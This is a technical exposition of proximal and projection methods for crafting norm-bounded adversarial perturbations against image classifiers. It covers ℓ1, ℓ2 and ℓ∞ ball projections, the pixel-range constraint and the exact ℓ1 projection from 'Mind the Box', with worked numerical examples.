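# Proximal Methods for Norm-Bounded Adversarial Attacks and Defences

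## The attack problem written as a loss plus an indicator function

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that compute a score for each possible label of a picture and output the label with the highest score. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how every pixel influences the scores, then shift thousands of pixels slightly until a wrong label has the highest score. Proximal methods are optimisation algorithms for objectives with one smooth part and one part that is non-smooth or infinite in places. They suit adversarial attacks because the attacker works under a size limit, which can be written as a function that is infinite for every perturbation over the limit.

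CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on a network that labels 90.81% of test images correctly. The attacks changed each number by at most 0.03, which is less than eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and accuracy fell to 67.26%.

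The clean input $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The network receives the attacked input $x+\delta$.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Four measures of size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}.$$

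A limit on the ℓ∞ norm caps the change in each entry but lets the attacker change all of them. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 measure is the number of changed entries, regardless of how much each one changed.

Despite the notation, ℓ0 is not a norm. Doubling $\delta$ must double its norm, but it doesn't change the number of non-zero entries, which is what ℓ0 counts. *PDPGD* (2021), which describes an attack that can minimise any of the four, calls ℓ0 a "quasinorm". That term is also a little loose, since a quasinorm must scale in the same way.

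A budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size the attacker may use, means nothing until one names the norm. For a vector with $n$ entries,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

and the factor $\sqrt n$ is large for images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of network models of the brain, works this out for pictures with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. An ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 there permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 388 × 0.0118, or about 4.6 (the paper rounds it to 5).

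No such conversion exists for ℓ0. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the inequalities above to extend its ℓ2 theory to ℓ∞ and ℓ1, but excludes ℓ0 because a single entry may change by an arbitrary amount, so even an ℓ0 radius of 1 can do serious damage in the worst case. For images, the pixel range limits the change, since every entry of $x+\delta$ must lie in $[0,1]$. No entry can then move by more than 1, and a perturbation that changes $k$ entries has an ℓ2 norm of at most $\sqrt k$. Even so, changing one entry from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Liang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10.

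### Two problems for the attacker

A fixed-budget attack takes $\varepsilon$ as given and looks for the most harmful perturbation within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

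A minimum-norm attack drops the budget and asks how little it takes to change the answer. With $z_k$ for the score of label $k$,

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) poses this problem for all four measures of size. Solving it would also settle the fixed-budget question, because some perturbation within budget $\varepsilon$ fools the network exactly when the smallest fooling perturbation has size at most $\varepsilon$. Given that smallest size for every test image, one could compute the robust accuracy (the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack) at every budget by counting the correctly classified images whose smallest fooling perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$.

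This matters in practice because the curves of two networks can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved the ℓ2 budget away from the standard benchmark's value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 changed rank by five places or more. Attacks find a perturbation that works, but it may not be the smallest one. Its size is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve makes networks look at least as robust as they are.

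The fixed-budget problem is also an approximation, since the attacker wants a wrong label but maximises a loss instead. A common alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss, $\max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y$, which is positive when a wrong label scores highest and negative when the correct one does. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, Liang and colleagues ran the same gradient attack with both losses. It left 69.44% of the images correctly labelled with cross-entropy and 67.71% with the margin loss, a modest gap due entirely to the choice of objective. Only 67.33% were still correctly labelled after both runs, so each run had broken some images that the other missed.

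### Moving the constraint into the objective

Collect everything the attacker may do into one admissible set,

$$C=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^n\},$$

which is a norm ball intersected with the pixel range. The indicator function of $C$ is

$$\iota_C(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\delta\in C,\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Probability theory uses the same name for a function with values 1 and 0, which is a different object. With $f(\delta)=-L(x+\delta,y)$, the fixed-budget attack becomes

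$$\min_{\delta}\; f(\delta)+\iota_C(\delta).$$

From here on, $f$ is the *negative* loss, which the attacker minimises, and $\nabla f$ is its gradient with respect to $\delta$. Attack papers often write the update with a plus sign and the gradient of $L$, which is equivalent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $y'$ can use $f(\delta)=L(x+\delta,y')$, without the minus sign, and nothing else changes.

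Optimisation texts call such a sum a composite objective, $f+g$, where $f$ is smooth and $g$ may be non-smooth or take infinite values. Early attack papers used this form. *EAD* (2017) minimises the sum of a smooth term, a multiple of the ℓ1 norm and the indicator function of the pixel range. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) includes the indicator function of the set $C$ above, with the ℓ∞ norm.

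The indicator is $+\infty$ outside $C$ because a finite penalty can let the minimiser exceed the budget. Take an input with a single entry, and suppose that the loss rises at a constant rate $a$, so $f(\delta)=-a\delta$. Replace $\iota_C$ by the quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\max(\delta-\varepsilon,0)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta=\varepsilon+a/\rho$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, $a=2$ and $\rho=100$, the solution is 0.05, two thirds over budget. A larger $\rho$ shrinks the excess but never removes it, because the penalty is flat at the boundary while $f$ is still falling there. A penalty with a kink, $\rho\max(\delta-\varepsilon,0)$, does give $\delta=\varepsilon$ if $\rho>a$, but choosing such a $\rho$ requires knowing $a$, and in a neural network the slope differs from image to image and from point to point. Liang and colleagues similarly object that minimum-norm attacks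 that turn the misclassification constraint into a penalty can return points that violate the constraint.

Because $\iota_C$ is $+\infty$ outside $C$, there is no penalty weight to tune. Every admissible perturbation, even $\delta=0$, has a lower objective value than every inadmissible one, so the minimisers of $f+\iota_C$ are the solutions of the constrained problem.

How well the theory works depends on two properties of $\iota_C$, both determined by $C$. The function is convex when $C$ is convex, meaning that $C$ contains the whole segment between any two of its points. It is lower semicontinuous (its value never jumps upward at a limit point) when $C$ is closed. A budget of the form $\|\delta\|<\varepsilon$ does not give a closed set, because a sequence of admissible perturbations can converge to an inadmissible one, and a point outside the set would have no nearest point inside it. The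 ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and the pixel range are all closed and convex. So is the intersection of a ball with the pixel range, which is never empty because it always contains $\delta=0$. The ℓ0 ball is closed but not convex. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have one non-zero entry, but their midpoint has two.

Attacks satisfy the theory's assumptions about $f$ less well than those about $g$. *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (2019) states that its proximal attack requires $g$ to be closed and convex, and the gradient of $f$ to change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The assumption on $f$ often fails at isolated places because many networks contain activation functions with kinks, where no gradient exists, but practitioners proceed anyway. For a deep network, $f$ is also not convex, so the guarantees of reaching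 a global minimum do not apply.

### The proximal operator

The indicator function is awkward for gradient descent. It is flat inside $C$ and infinite outside, so it has no slope to follow. Proximal methods handle it by solving a small exact problem in place of a gradient step. For a function $g$ and a step size $t>0$, the proximal operator sends a point $v$ to

$$\operatorname{prox}_{tg}(v)=\arg\min_{p}\Big\{g(p)+\frac{1}{2t}\|p-v\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

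The distance in this definition is Euclidean, whichever norm defines the budget. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, describe the result as a compromise between making $g$ small and staying near $v$. A larger step size $t$ lets $p$ move further towards the minimum of $g$. If $g$ is convex, lower semicontinuous and finite somewhere, there is exactly one minimiser for every $v$.

For the indicator function, the definition collapses in two lines:

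$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{prox}_{t\iota_C}(v)&=\arg\min_{p}\Big\{\iota_C(p)+\frac{1}{2t}\|p-v\|_2^2\Big\}=\arg\min_{p\in C}\frac{1}{2t}\|p-v\|_2^2\\&=\arg\min_{p\in C}\|p-v\|_2=P_C(v).\end{aligned}$$

The infinite value rules out every $p$ outside $C$, and the positive factor $1/(2t)$ does not affect which $p$ is closest. The proximal operator of $\iota_C$ is therefore the projection $P_C$, which maps $v$ to its nearest point in $C$ and does not depend on $t$. *Proximal Splitting Methods in Signal Processing* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2009) describes how Moreau worked in the opposite direction in 1962, writing the projection as a minimisation involving $\iota_C$ and then replacing $\iota_C$ with an arbitrary convex function. A proximal gradient step is a gradient step on $f$ followed by $\operatorname{prox}_{tg}$, and when $g=\iota_C$ it is a step of projected gradient descent.

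A norm behaves differently. Take one entry again, with $v=0.05$. Projection onto the interval $[-0.03,0.03]$ gives 0.03 for every step size. The proximal operator of $g(p)=|p|$ moves $v$ towards zero by $t$ and stops if it gets there, so the result is 0.04 for $t=0.01$, 0.02 for $t=0.03$, and 0 for $t=0.1$. The lecture slides *The proximal mapping* give the general rule,

$$\operatorname{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|}(v)=v-P_{tB_*}(v),\qquad B_*=\{w:\|w\|_*\le 1\},$$

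where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest value of $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le1$. The step size sets the radius of the ball $tB_*$, so it cannot cancel.

Changing the step size leaves a hard budget unchanged, but with a penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_1$ the shrinkage must change too. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the amount of shrinkage as the step size times $\lambda$, so code that halves the step but not the shrinkage inadvertently doubles the penalty. *EAD* states its operator for a step size of $t=1$, where the shrinkage equals the weight on the ℓ1 norm.

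Some attacks need $g$ to include both a norm and a constraint. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), which attacks networks that label every pixel of an image, uses the ℓ∞ norm plus an indicator function. The paper notes that the proximal operator of a sum is in general neither the sum of the separate operators nor one applied after the other. The same problem arises when combining a norm ball with the pixel range. The sum of their indicator functions is the indicator function of their intersection, but projecting onto one set and then the other may not give the nearest point in the intersection.

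### When no small move helps

Without constraints, a minimum of $f$ has zero gradient. Under a budget this test is useless, since the best perturbation usually sits on the boundary of $C$ with the loss still rising outward. The right condition for convex $C$ is that no admissible direction leads downhill:

$$\langle\nabla f(\delta^\star),\,\delta-\delta^\star\rangle\ge0\quad\text{for every }\delta\in C.$$

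Geometrically, $-\nabla f(\delta^\star)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, must lie in the normal cone of $C$ at $\delta^\star$, the set of directions that point straight out of $C$ there. This cone contains only the zero vector if $\delta^\star$ is inside $C$, is a single ray if $\delta^\star$ is on a smooth stretch of the boundary, and is a wedge if $\delta^\star$ is at a corner.

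The condition ties in neatly with projection. A point $p\in C$ is the projection of $v$ precisely when $v-p$ lies in the normal cone at $p$, a special case of the characterisation of proximal operators in Combettes and Pesquet. Put $p=\delta^\star$ and $v=\delta^\star-t\nabla f(\delta^\star)$. Then $v-p=-t\nabla f(\delta^\star)$, and multiplying by a positive $t$ does not take a vector out of a cone. So $\delta^\star$ satisfies the condition exactly when

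$$\delta^\star=P_C\big(\delta^\star-t\nabla f(\delta^\star)\big),$$

for any step size at all: a projected gradient step leaves it where it is.

Ignoring the pixel range, suppose $C$ is an ℓ2 ball. If $\delta^\star$ is in the interior, the gradient there must be zero. If it is on the boundary, the outward normal points along $\delta^\star$, so $-\nabla f(\delta^\star)=\mu\,\delta^\star$ for some $\mu\ge0$. If the negative gradient had any component along the surface of the ball, the attacker could reduce $f$ by moving that way. For example, with two entries, $\nabla f=(-3,4)$ everywhere and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the solution is $\delta^\star=(0.3,-0.4)$, which is parallel to $(3,-4)$ and has length 0.5.

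On an ℓ∞ ball the condition splits into one for each entry:

- if $\delta^\star_i=\varepsilon$, then $\partial f/\partial\delta_i\le0$;
- if $\delta^\star_i=-\varepsilon$, then $\partial f/\partial\delta_i\ge0$;
- if $\delta^\star_i$ lies strictly between the bounds, then $\partial f/\partial\delta_i=0$.

With the same gradient and budget, the solution is the corner $(0.5,-0.5)$, which depends only on the sign of each partial derivative, not its size. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same rule from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard multiplier conditions of constrained optimisation. The pixel range only narrows the interval for each entry, so it is easy to add back here. A pixel value of 0.99 with $\varepsilon=0.03$ may move down by 0.03 but up by only 0.01, and the rule holds with those limits in place of $\pm\varepsilon$. On the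 ℓ2 ball, entries that have hit a pixel limit are no longer proportional to their partial derivatives, but the others still are.

One can also measure how far a perturbation is from meeting the condition. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes the quantity

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in C}\,\langle\delta'-\delta,\,-\nabla f(\delta)\rangle,$$

which is never negative for an admissible $\delta$ and equals zero when the condition holds. It is a first-order estimate of the loss still available within the budget. For the ℓ∞ ball, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of one popular training defence, writes out the closed form, which in the present signs is $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(\delta)\|_1+\langle\delta,\nabla f(\delta)\rangle$. In the two-entry example, an attack that stopped at $(0.5,0)$ would score $0.5\times7-1.5=2$,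 all of it from the second entry.

Standard attacks stop after a preset number of iterations and do not check for stationarity. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, the usual evaluation package, for more than the default number of iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 larger ones. The iteration with the best result varied widely between images and often came after the default stopping point. A stationarity check would detect an attack that stops too soon, but not one that has settled on a poor solution, which can easily happen when $f$ is not convex. For example, if the loss is flat around the clean input, the check already gives a score of zero at $\delta=0$.

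## Computing projections and proximal steps for norm balls

A proximal attack projects or shrinks the perturbation after every gradient step, often hundreds of times per image, so the operation has to take much less compute than a pass through the network. Exact formulas exist for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Keeping pixels within their valid range complicates them, most of all for ℓ1, where the standard gradient attacks used an approximation until 2021.

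### Projecting onto the three balls

Let $v$ be the perturbation after a gradient step. Ignoring the pixel range for now, we want the nearest $p$ to $v$ with $\|p\|\le\varepsilon$. If $\|v\|\le\varepsilon$, then $p=v$.

For ℓ∞, the squared distance $\sum_i(p_i-v_i)^2$ and the constraint both treat each entry separately. Each $p_i$ is simply the nearest number to $v_i$ in $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, so the projection clips:

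$$p_i=\min\{\max\{v_i,-\varepsilon\},\varepsilon\}.$$

For ℓ2, the triangle inequality gives $\|p-v\|_2\ge\|v\|_2-\|p\|_2\ge\|v\|_2-\varepsilon$ for every $p$ in the ball. The point $p=\varepsilon v/\|v\|_2$ attains this bound, so the projection rescales $v$ to length $\varepsilon$ and keeps its direction.

The ℓ1 ball takes more work, because the entries share one budget. The nearest point never has an entry of the opposite sign to $v_i$, since flipping that sign would bring it closer to $v$ at no cost in norm. It is therefore enough to find magnitudes $q_i\ge0$ that add up to $\varepsilon$ and lie as close as possible to $|v_i|$. With a multiplier $\tau$ for the sum, setting the derivative of $\tfrac12(q_i-|v_i|)^2+\tau q_i$ to zero gives $q_i=|v_i|-\tau$ where that is positive, and $q_i=0$ elsewhere. Restoring the signs,

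$$p_i=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max\{|v_i|-\tau,0\},\qquad \sum_i\max\{|v_i|-\tau,0\}=\varepsilon.$$

This operation is soft-thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by $\tau$ and sets entries smaller than $\tau$ in magnitude to zero. The sum on the right falls continuously from $\|v\|_1$ to 0 as $\tau$ grows, so exactly one $\tau$ satisfies the equation.

To find it, sort the magnitudes so that $u_1\ge u_2\ge\dots\ge u_n$. If $k$ entries survive, the threshold must be

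$$\tau_k=\frac{u_1+\dots+u_k-\varepsilon}{k},$$

and the right $k$ is the largest one with $u_k>\tau_k$. Take $v=(0.8,-0.5,0.1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.7$. Then $\tau_1=0.1$ and $\tau_2=0.3$, and both pass the test. But $\tau_3\approx0.23$ is larger than $u_3=0.1$, so two entries survive, $\tau=0.3$ and the projection is $(0.5,-0.2,0)$.

These methods originated outside research on adversarial attacks. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) describes how taking absolute values turns the task into a projection onto a simplex, the set of non-negative vectors with a fixed sum. *Projection Onto A Simplex* (2011) solves that problem exactly with one sort and at most $n$ further comparisons. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2011) uses the same threshold rule in statistics.

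Clipping and rescaling take $O(n)$ time. Sorting makes the ℓ1 projection $O(n\log n)$, although *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) notes that the most efficient algorithms need only $O(n)$. The difference hardly matters for an attack, because an image has far fewer entries than a typical network has weights. *PDPGD* treats the running time of these operations as negligible for the same reason.

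### The Moreau decomposition

An attack that penalises the norm instead of capping it needs the proximal operator of the norm. The previous section gave the rule $\operatorname{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|}(v)=v-P_{tB_*}(v)$, where $B_*$ is the unit ball of the dual norm. It is a special case of the Moreau decomposition, which holds for any closed convex $g$ that is finite somewhere and never $-\infty$:

$$\operatorname{prox}_{tg}(v)+t\operatorname{prox}_{g^*/t}(v/t)=v,\qquad g^*(w)=\sup_p\{\langle w,p\rangle-g(p)\}.$$

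The function $g^*$ is the convex conjugate of $g$.

The proof uses subgradients, which replace the gradient where a convex function has a kink. A vector $q$ is a subgradient of $g$ at $p$ if the linear function with slope $q$ that touches $g$ at $p$ never rises above $g$. Let $p=\operatorname{prox}_{tg}(v)$ and $q=(v-p)/t$. Since $p$ minimises $g(p)+\|p-v\|_2^2/(2t)$, $q$ is a subgradient of $g$ at $p$. By a standard duality fact, $p$ is also a subgradient of $g^*$ at $q$. Substituting $p=v-tq$ gives the optimality condition for $q=\operatorname{prox}_{g^*/t}(v/t)$, and $p+tq=v$ by the definition of $q$.

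When $g$ is a norm $\|\cdot\|$, its conjugate $g^*(w)=\sup_p\,(\langle w,p\rangle-\|p\|)$ is the indicator function $\iota_{B_*}$ of the dual unit ball $B_*=\{w:\|w\|_*\le1\}$. If $\|w\|_*\le1$, then $\langle w,p\rangle\le\|p\|$ for every $p$, so the supremum is 0, attained at $p=0$. If $\|w\|_*>1$, then $\langle w,p\rangle>\|p\|$ for some $p$, and scaling up that $p$ makes the difference arbitrarily large. The proximal operator of $g^*$ is therefore the projection $P_{B_*}$, and $t\,P_{B_*}(v/t)=P_{tB_*}(v)$ for $t>0$.

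The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Each of the three projections therefore yields a proximal operator:

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_1}(v)_i&=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max\{|v_i|-t,0\},\\ \operatorname{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_2}(v)&=\max\{1-t/\|v\|_2,\,0\}\,v,\\ \operatorname{prox}_{t\|\cdot\|_\infty}(v)_i&=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\min\{|v_i|,\tau\}.\end{aligned}$$

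In the last line, $\tau$ is the threshold for projecting $v$ onto the ℓ1 ball of radius $t$. Subtracting the soft-thresholded vector from $v$ leaves $v$ clipped at $\pm\tau$, with $\tau$ chosen so that the clipping removes exactly $t$ in total. If $\|v\|_1\le t$, the result is zero. (At $v=0$, the ℓ2 operator also returns zero.)

The operators behave quite differently on the same vector. For $v=(0.8,-0.5,0.1)$ with $\varepsilon=t=0.7$:

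| Norm | Projection onto the ball of radius 0.7 | Proximal operator of 0.7 times the norm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.7, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) |
| ℓ2 | (0.59, −0.37, 0.07) | (0.21, −0.13, 0.03) |
| ℓ1 | (0.5, −0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |

The projection of $v$ onto a norm ball and the proximal operator of the dual norm, scaled by the ball's radius, add up to $v$. For example, projecting $v=(0.8,-0.5,0.1)$ onto the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.7 gives $(0.7,-0.5,0.1)$, and the proximal operator of the ℓ1 norm scaled by 0.7 gives the remainder, $(0.1,0,0)$. The ℓ1 penalty therefore needs only a fixed threshold, like projection onto the ℓ∞ ball, while the ℓ∞ penalty needs the sort used to project onto the ℓ1 ball.

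It is easy to use the wrong ball. If the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, subtracting the projection onto the ℓ1 ball gives $(0.3,-0.3,0.1)$, which has no zeros, although an attacker usually chooses an ℓ1 penalty to get zeros. *PDPGD* describes the set in its general formula as the unit ℓp ball instead of the unit ball of the dual norm, but its ℓ∞ operator correctly projects onto the ℓ1 ball. Its printed soft-thresholding formula also omits the absolute value and, taken literally, would set every negative entry to zero. The ℓ0 measure has no dual ball, so its thresholding rule needs a separate derivation.

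### Adding the pixel range

The requirement $x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$ means each $\delta_i$ must lie in the interval $[-x_i,1-x_i]$, which always contains zero. To project onto the set $H$ of perturbations that meet this requirement, we clip each entry to its interval.

For ℓ∞, the budget is also an interval for each entry, so the admissible values run from $\max\{-\varepsilon,-x_i\}$ to $\min\{\varepsilon,1-x_i\}$. Clipping to the budget and the pixel range in turn, in either order, gives the same result as clipping once to their intersection. If $v_i$ lies below the intersection, the two clips raise it to the larger of the two lower limits, and neither upper limit changes the result because the intervals overlap. The same argument applies if $v_i$ lies above the intersection. The usual code for ℓ∞ attacks, which clips to the budget and then to the pixel range, therefore computes the projection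 exactly.

Liang and colleagues obtain this from a more general fact about functions of one variable, which covers penalties too. Suppose that $g$ is separable, meaning $g(p)=\sum_ig_i(p_i)$, with each $g_i$ closed and convex. Then, provided that some point of $H$ has finite $g$,

$$\operatorname{prox}_{t(g+\iota_H)}(v)=P_H\big(\operatorname{prox}_{tg}(v)\big).$$

For the proof, consider one entry and let $\varphi(p)=g_i(p)+(p-v_i)^2/(2t)$. This function is strictly convex, and its unique minimiser $p^\star$ is the proximal step without the pixel range. If $p^\star$ lies inside the interval, it is also the minimiser there. If $p^\star$ lies above the interval, $\varphi$ decreases throughout the interval, so the minimiser there is the upper end, which is where clipping puts $p^\star$. By the same argument, if $p^\star$ lies below the interval, the minimiser is the lower end. Since the objective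 is a sum over entries and $H$ restricts each one separately, solving for every entry solves the whole problem.

The proximal step must come before clipping. With $g_i(p)=|p|$, $t=0.2$, $v_i=0.8$ and the interval $[-0.5,0.5]$, the proximal step gives 0.6 and clipping then gives 0.5, which is correct. Clipping first and then shrinking gives 0.3 instead.

An ℓ1 penalty is separable, so an attack such as EAD can soft-threshold and then clip without error. *PDPGD* applies the norm's proximal operator and then clips for every norm, but this is only approximate for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which are not separable. For example, if $v=(0.8,0.8)$, $t=0.4$, and the first entry may not exceed 0.1, the ℓ∞ operator gives $(0.6,0.6)$ and clipping gives $(0.1,0.6)$. The true minimiser is $(0.1,0.4)$, because the first entry no longer affects the maximum and all the shrinkage applies to the second. The segmentation attack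 from the previous section finds this point by ternary search.

### The ℓ2 ball within the pixel range

For a hard ℓ2 budget, most code projects onto the ball and $H$ in sequence. Both orders give an admissible perturbation. Clipping a point of the ball moves its entries towards zero, so its norm cannot grow. Rescaling a point of $H$ moves it towards zero, and it stays in $H$ because $H$ is convex and contains zero. Liang and colleagues show by counterexample that neither order always gives the nearest admissible point. They found that clipping before rescaling was a much better approximation in practice, and AutoAttack uses that order.

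A two-pixel image shows why. Let $x=(0.9,0.5)$ and suppose that a gradient step has reached the target point $(1.7,0.9)$, so $v=(0.8,0.4)$. The first entry can increase by only 0.1. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, rescaling gives $(0.268,0.134)$ and clipping then gives $(0.1,0.134)$, whose length is 0.167, little more than half the budget. Clipping first gives $(0.1,0.4)$, and rescaling then gives $(0.073,0.291)$. This uses the whole budget but unnecessarily pulls the first entry back from its pixel limit.

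The exact point follows from the separable rule. Let $m_i$ be the room that entry $i$ has in the direction of $v_i$, which is $1-x_i$ if $v_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Attach a multiplier $\mu\ge0$ to the constraint $\tfrac12\|p\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. For a fixed $\mu$, each entry minimises $\tfrac12(p_i-v_i)^2+\tfrac\mu2p_i^2$ within its interval. Without the interval the answer is $v_i/(1+\mu)$, and the separable rule then allows clipping. With $s=1/(1+\mu)$,

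$$p_i(s)=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\min\{s|v_i|,\,m_i\},\qquad 0<s\le1.$$

If $\|p(1)\|_2\le\varepsilon$, clipping alone gives the exact projection. Otherwise the projection is $p(s)$, with $s$ chosen so that the clipped vector has length $\varepsilon$. This length never decreases as $s$ grows, so bisection can find $s$. Sorting the values $m_i/|v_i|$, at which each entry $i$ reaches its limit, gives $s$ exactly. Between consecutive values, the squared length is $s^2A+B$, where $A$ sums $v_i^2$ over the entries still below their limits and $B$ sums $m_i^2$ over the others, so $s$ solves $s^2A+B=\varepsilon^2$ in the interval that contains it.

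In the example, solving $0.16s^2+0.01=0.09$ gives $s=0.707$, so the nearest point is $(0.1,0.283)$. Its distance from $v$ is 0.710, compared with 0.735 for the point found by clipping first and 0.749 for the point found by rescaling first.

### The ℓ1 ball within the pixel range

With the same image, the same target point and an ℓ1 budget of 0.3, the error from projecting in sequence is easier to see. The projection of $v=(0.8,0.4)$ onto the ℓ1 ball has threshold 0.5 and equals $(0.3,0)$. This would raise the first pixel to 1.2, so clipping brings it back to 1. The attacked image is then $(1,0.5)$, which uses only 0.1 of the budget. The exact projection is $(1,0.7)$, which uses the whole budget by raising the first pixel by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. Clipping before projecting raises only the second pixel, by 0.3. This doesn't help here, because the result, $(0.9,0.8)$, is exactly as far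 from the target point as $(1,0.5)$.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that the exact projection costs essentially as much as projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone. Their Proposition 2.1, written for the perturbation, gives

$$p_i=\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max\big\{0,\min\{|v_i|-\lambda,\,m_i\}\big\}.$$

If $\sum_i\min\{|v_i|,m_i\}\le\varepsilon$, then $\lambda=0$ and clipping alone is enough. Otherwise $\lambda$ solves

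$$\sum_i\max\big\{0,\min\{|v_i|-\lambda,\,m_i\}\big\}=\varepsilon.$$

Croce and Hein prove this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, but the separable rule gives a shorter proof. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the problem has an ℓ1 penalty and a pixel-range constraint, so soft-thresholding by $\lambda$ and then clipping solves it.

As $\lambda$ increases from zero, an entry whose $|v_i|$ exceeds $m_i$ stays at its pixel limit until $\lambda=|v_i|-m_i$, then shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at $\lambda=|v_i|$. The left-hand side is therefore piecewise linear with at most $2n$ kinks. The algorithm sorts the kinks, checks them in order until the sum drops below $\varepsilon$, and solves one linear equation on the last segment. This takes $O(n\log n)$ time. In the example, the first entry stays at its limit of 0.1 until $\lambda=0.7$, so the second must satisfy $0.4-\lambda=0.2$,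 which gives $\lambda=0.2$. The plain ball projection used $\lambda=0.5$ because its sum included a change to the first pixel that exceeded the pixel's limit.

Sorted-threshold projections of this type had already appeared outside the attack literature. *Reconstructing Point Sets from Distance Distributions* (2018) computes one for vectors with entries in $[0,1]$ and a fixed sum, and builds on earlier work with upper and lower limits. Croce and Hein also acknowledge a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues that derived the form of the solution but gave no algorithm.

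An attack that projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips can lose part of its perturbation budget. Lemma 2.1 in *Mind the Box* states that the result never has a larger ℓ1 norm than the exact projection. Its norm is strictly smaller whenever the ball projection leaves the pixel range and the exact projection uses the full budget. Clipping moves entries straight back towards the clean image, so the ℓ1 norm falls by exactly the amount clipped off, which is 0.2 of the 0.3 in the example.

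The approximate projection pulls the attack inwards at almost every step. Croce and Hein describe part of the admissible set as hidden from the attack, although every point in it is still reachable, since both the approximate and exact projections leave an admissible perturbation unchanged. In their simulations of attack steps from random images and random starting perturbations, the approximate projection landed deep inside the ball when a step changed fewer than about 50 entries, while the exact one stayed on the surface. SLIDE, a 2019 ℓ1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes 31 entries per step on CIFAR-10.

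The problem is most severe for ℓ1 because the usual budgets are large. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use $\varepsilon=12$, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. At every corner of the ℓ1 ball, a single entry changes by 12, but the pixel range allows a change of at most 1.

### The steepest step and its sparsity

The same conflict affects the gradient step. Let $w$ be the gradient of the loss, which the attacker wants to increase. The perturbation that maximizes $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ subject to $\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon$ changes only the entry with the largest $|w_i|$, by $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Changing one entry per iteration is very slow, so SLIDE changes the 1% of entries with the largest gradients, by equal amounts. Croce and Hein point out that Tramèr and Boneh chose this for efficiency, without deriving it from the problem.

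With the pixel range included, a sparse but non-trivial step comes out of the mathematics. Proposition 2.2 in *Mind the Box* solves

$$\max_\delta\;\langle w,\delta\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

by a greedy rule. Rank the entries by $|w_i|$, push the top one to its pixel limit, then the next, and continue until the budget runs out, so that the last entry may move only part of the way. For $x=(0.9,0.5)$, $w=(2,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the first entry takes 0.1 and the second takes the remaining 0.2.

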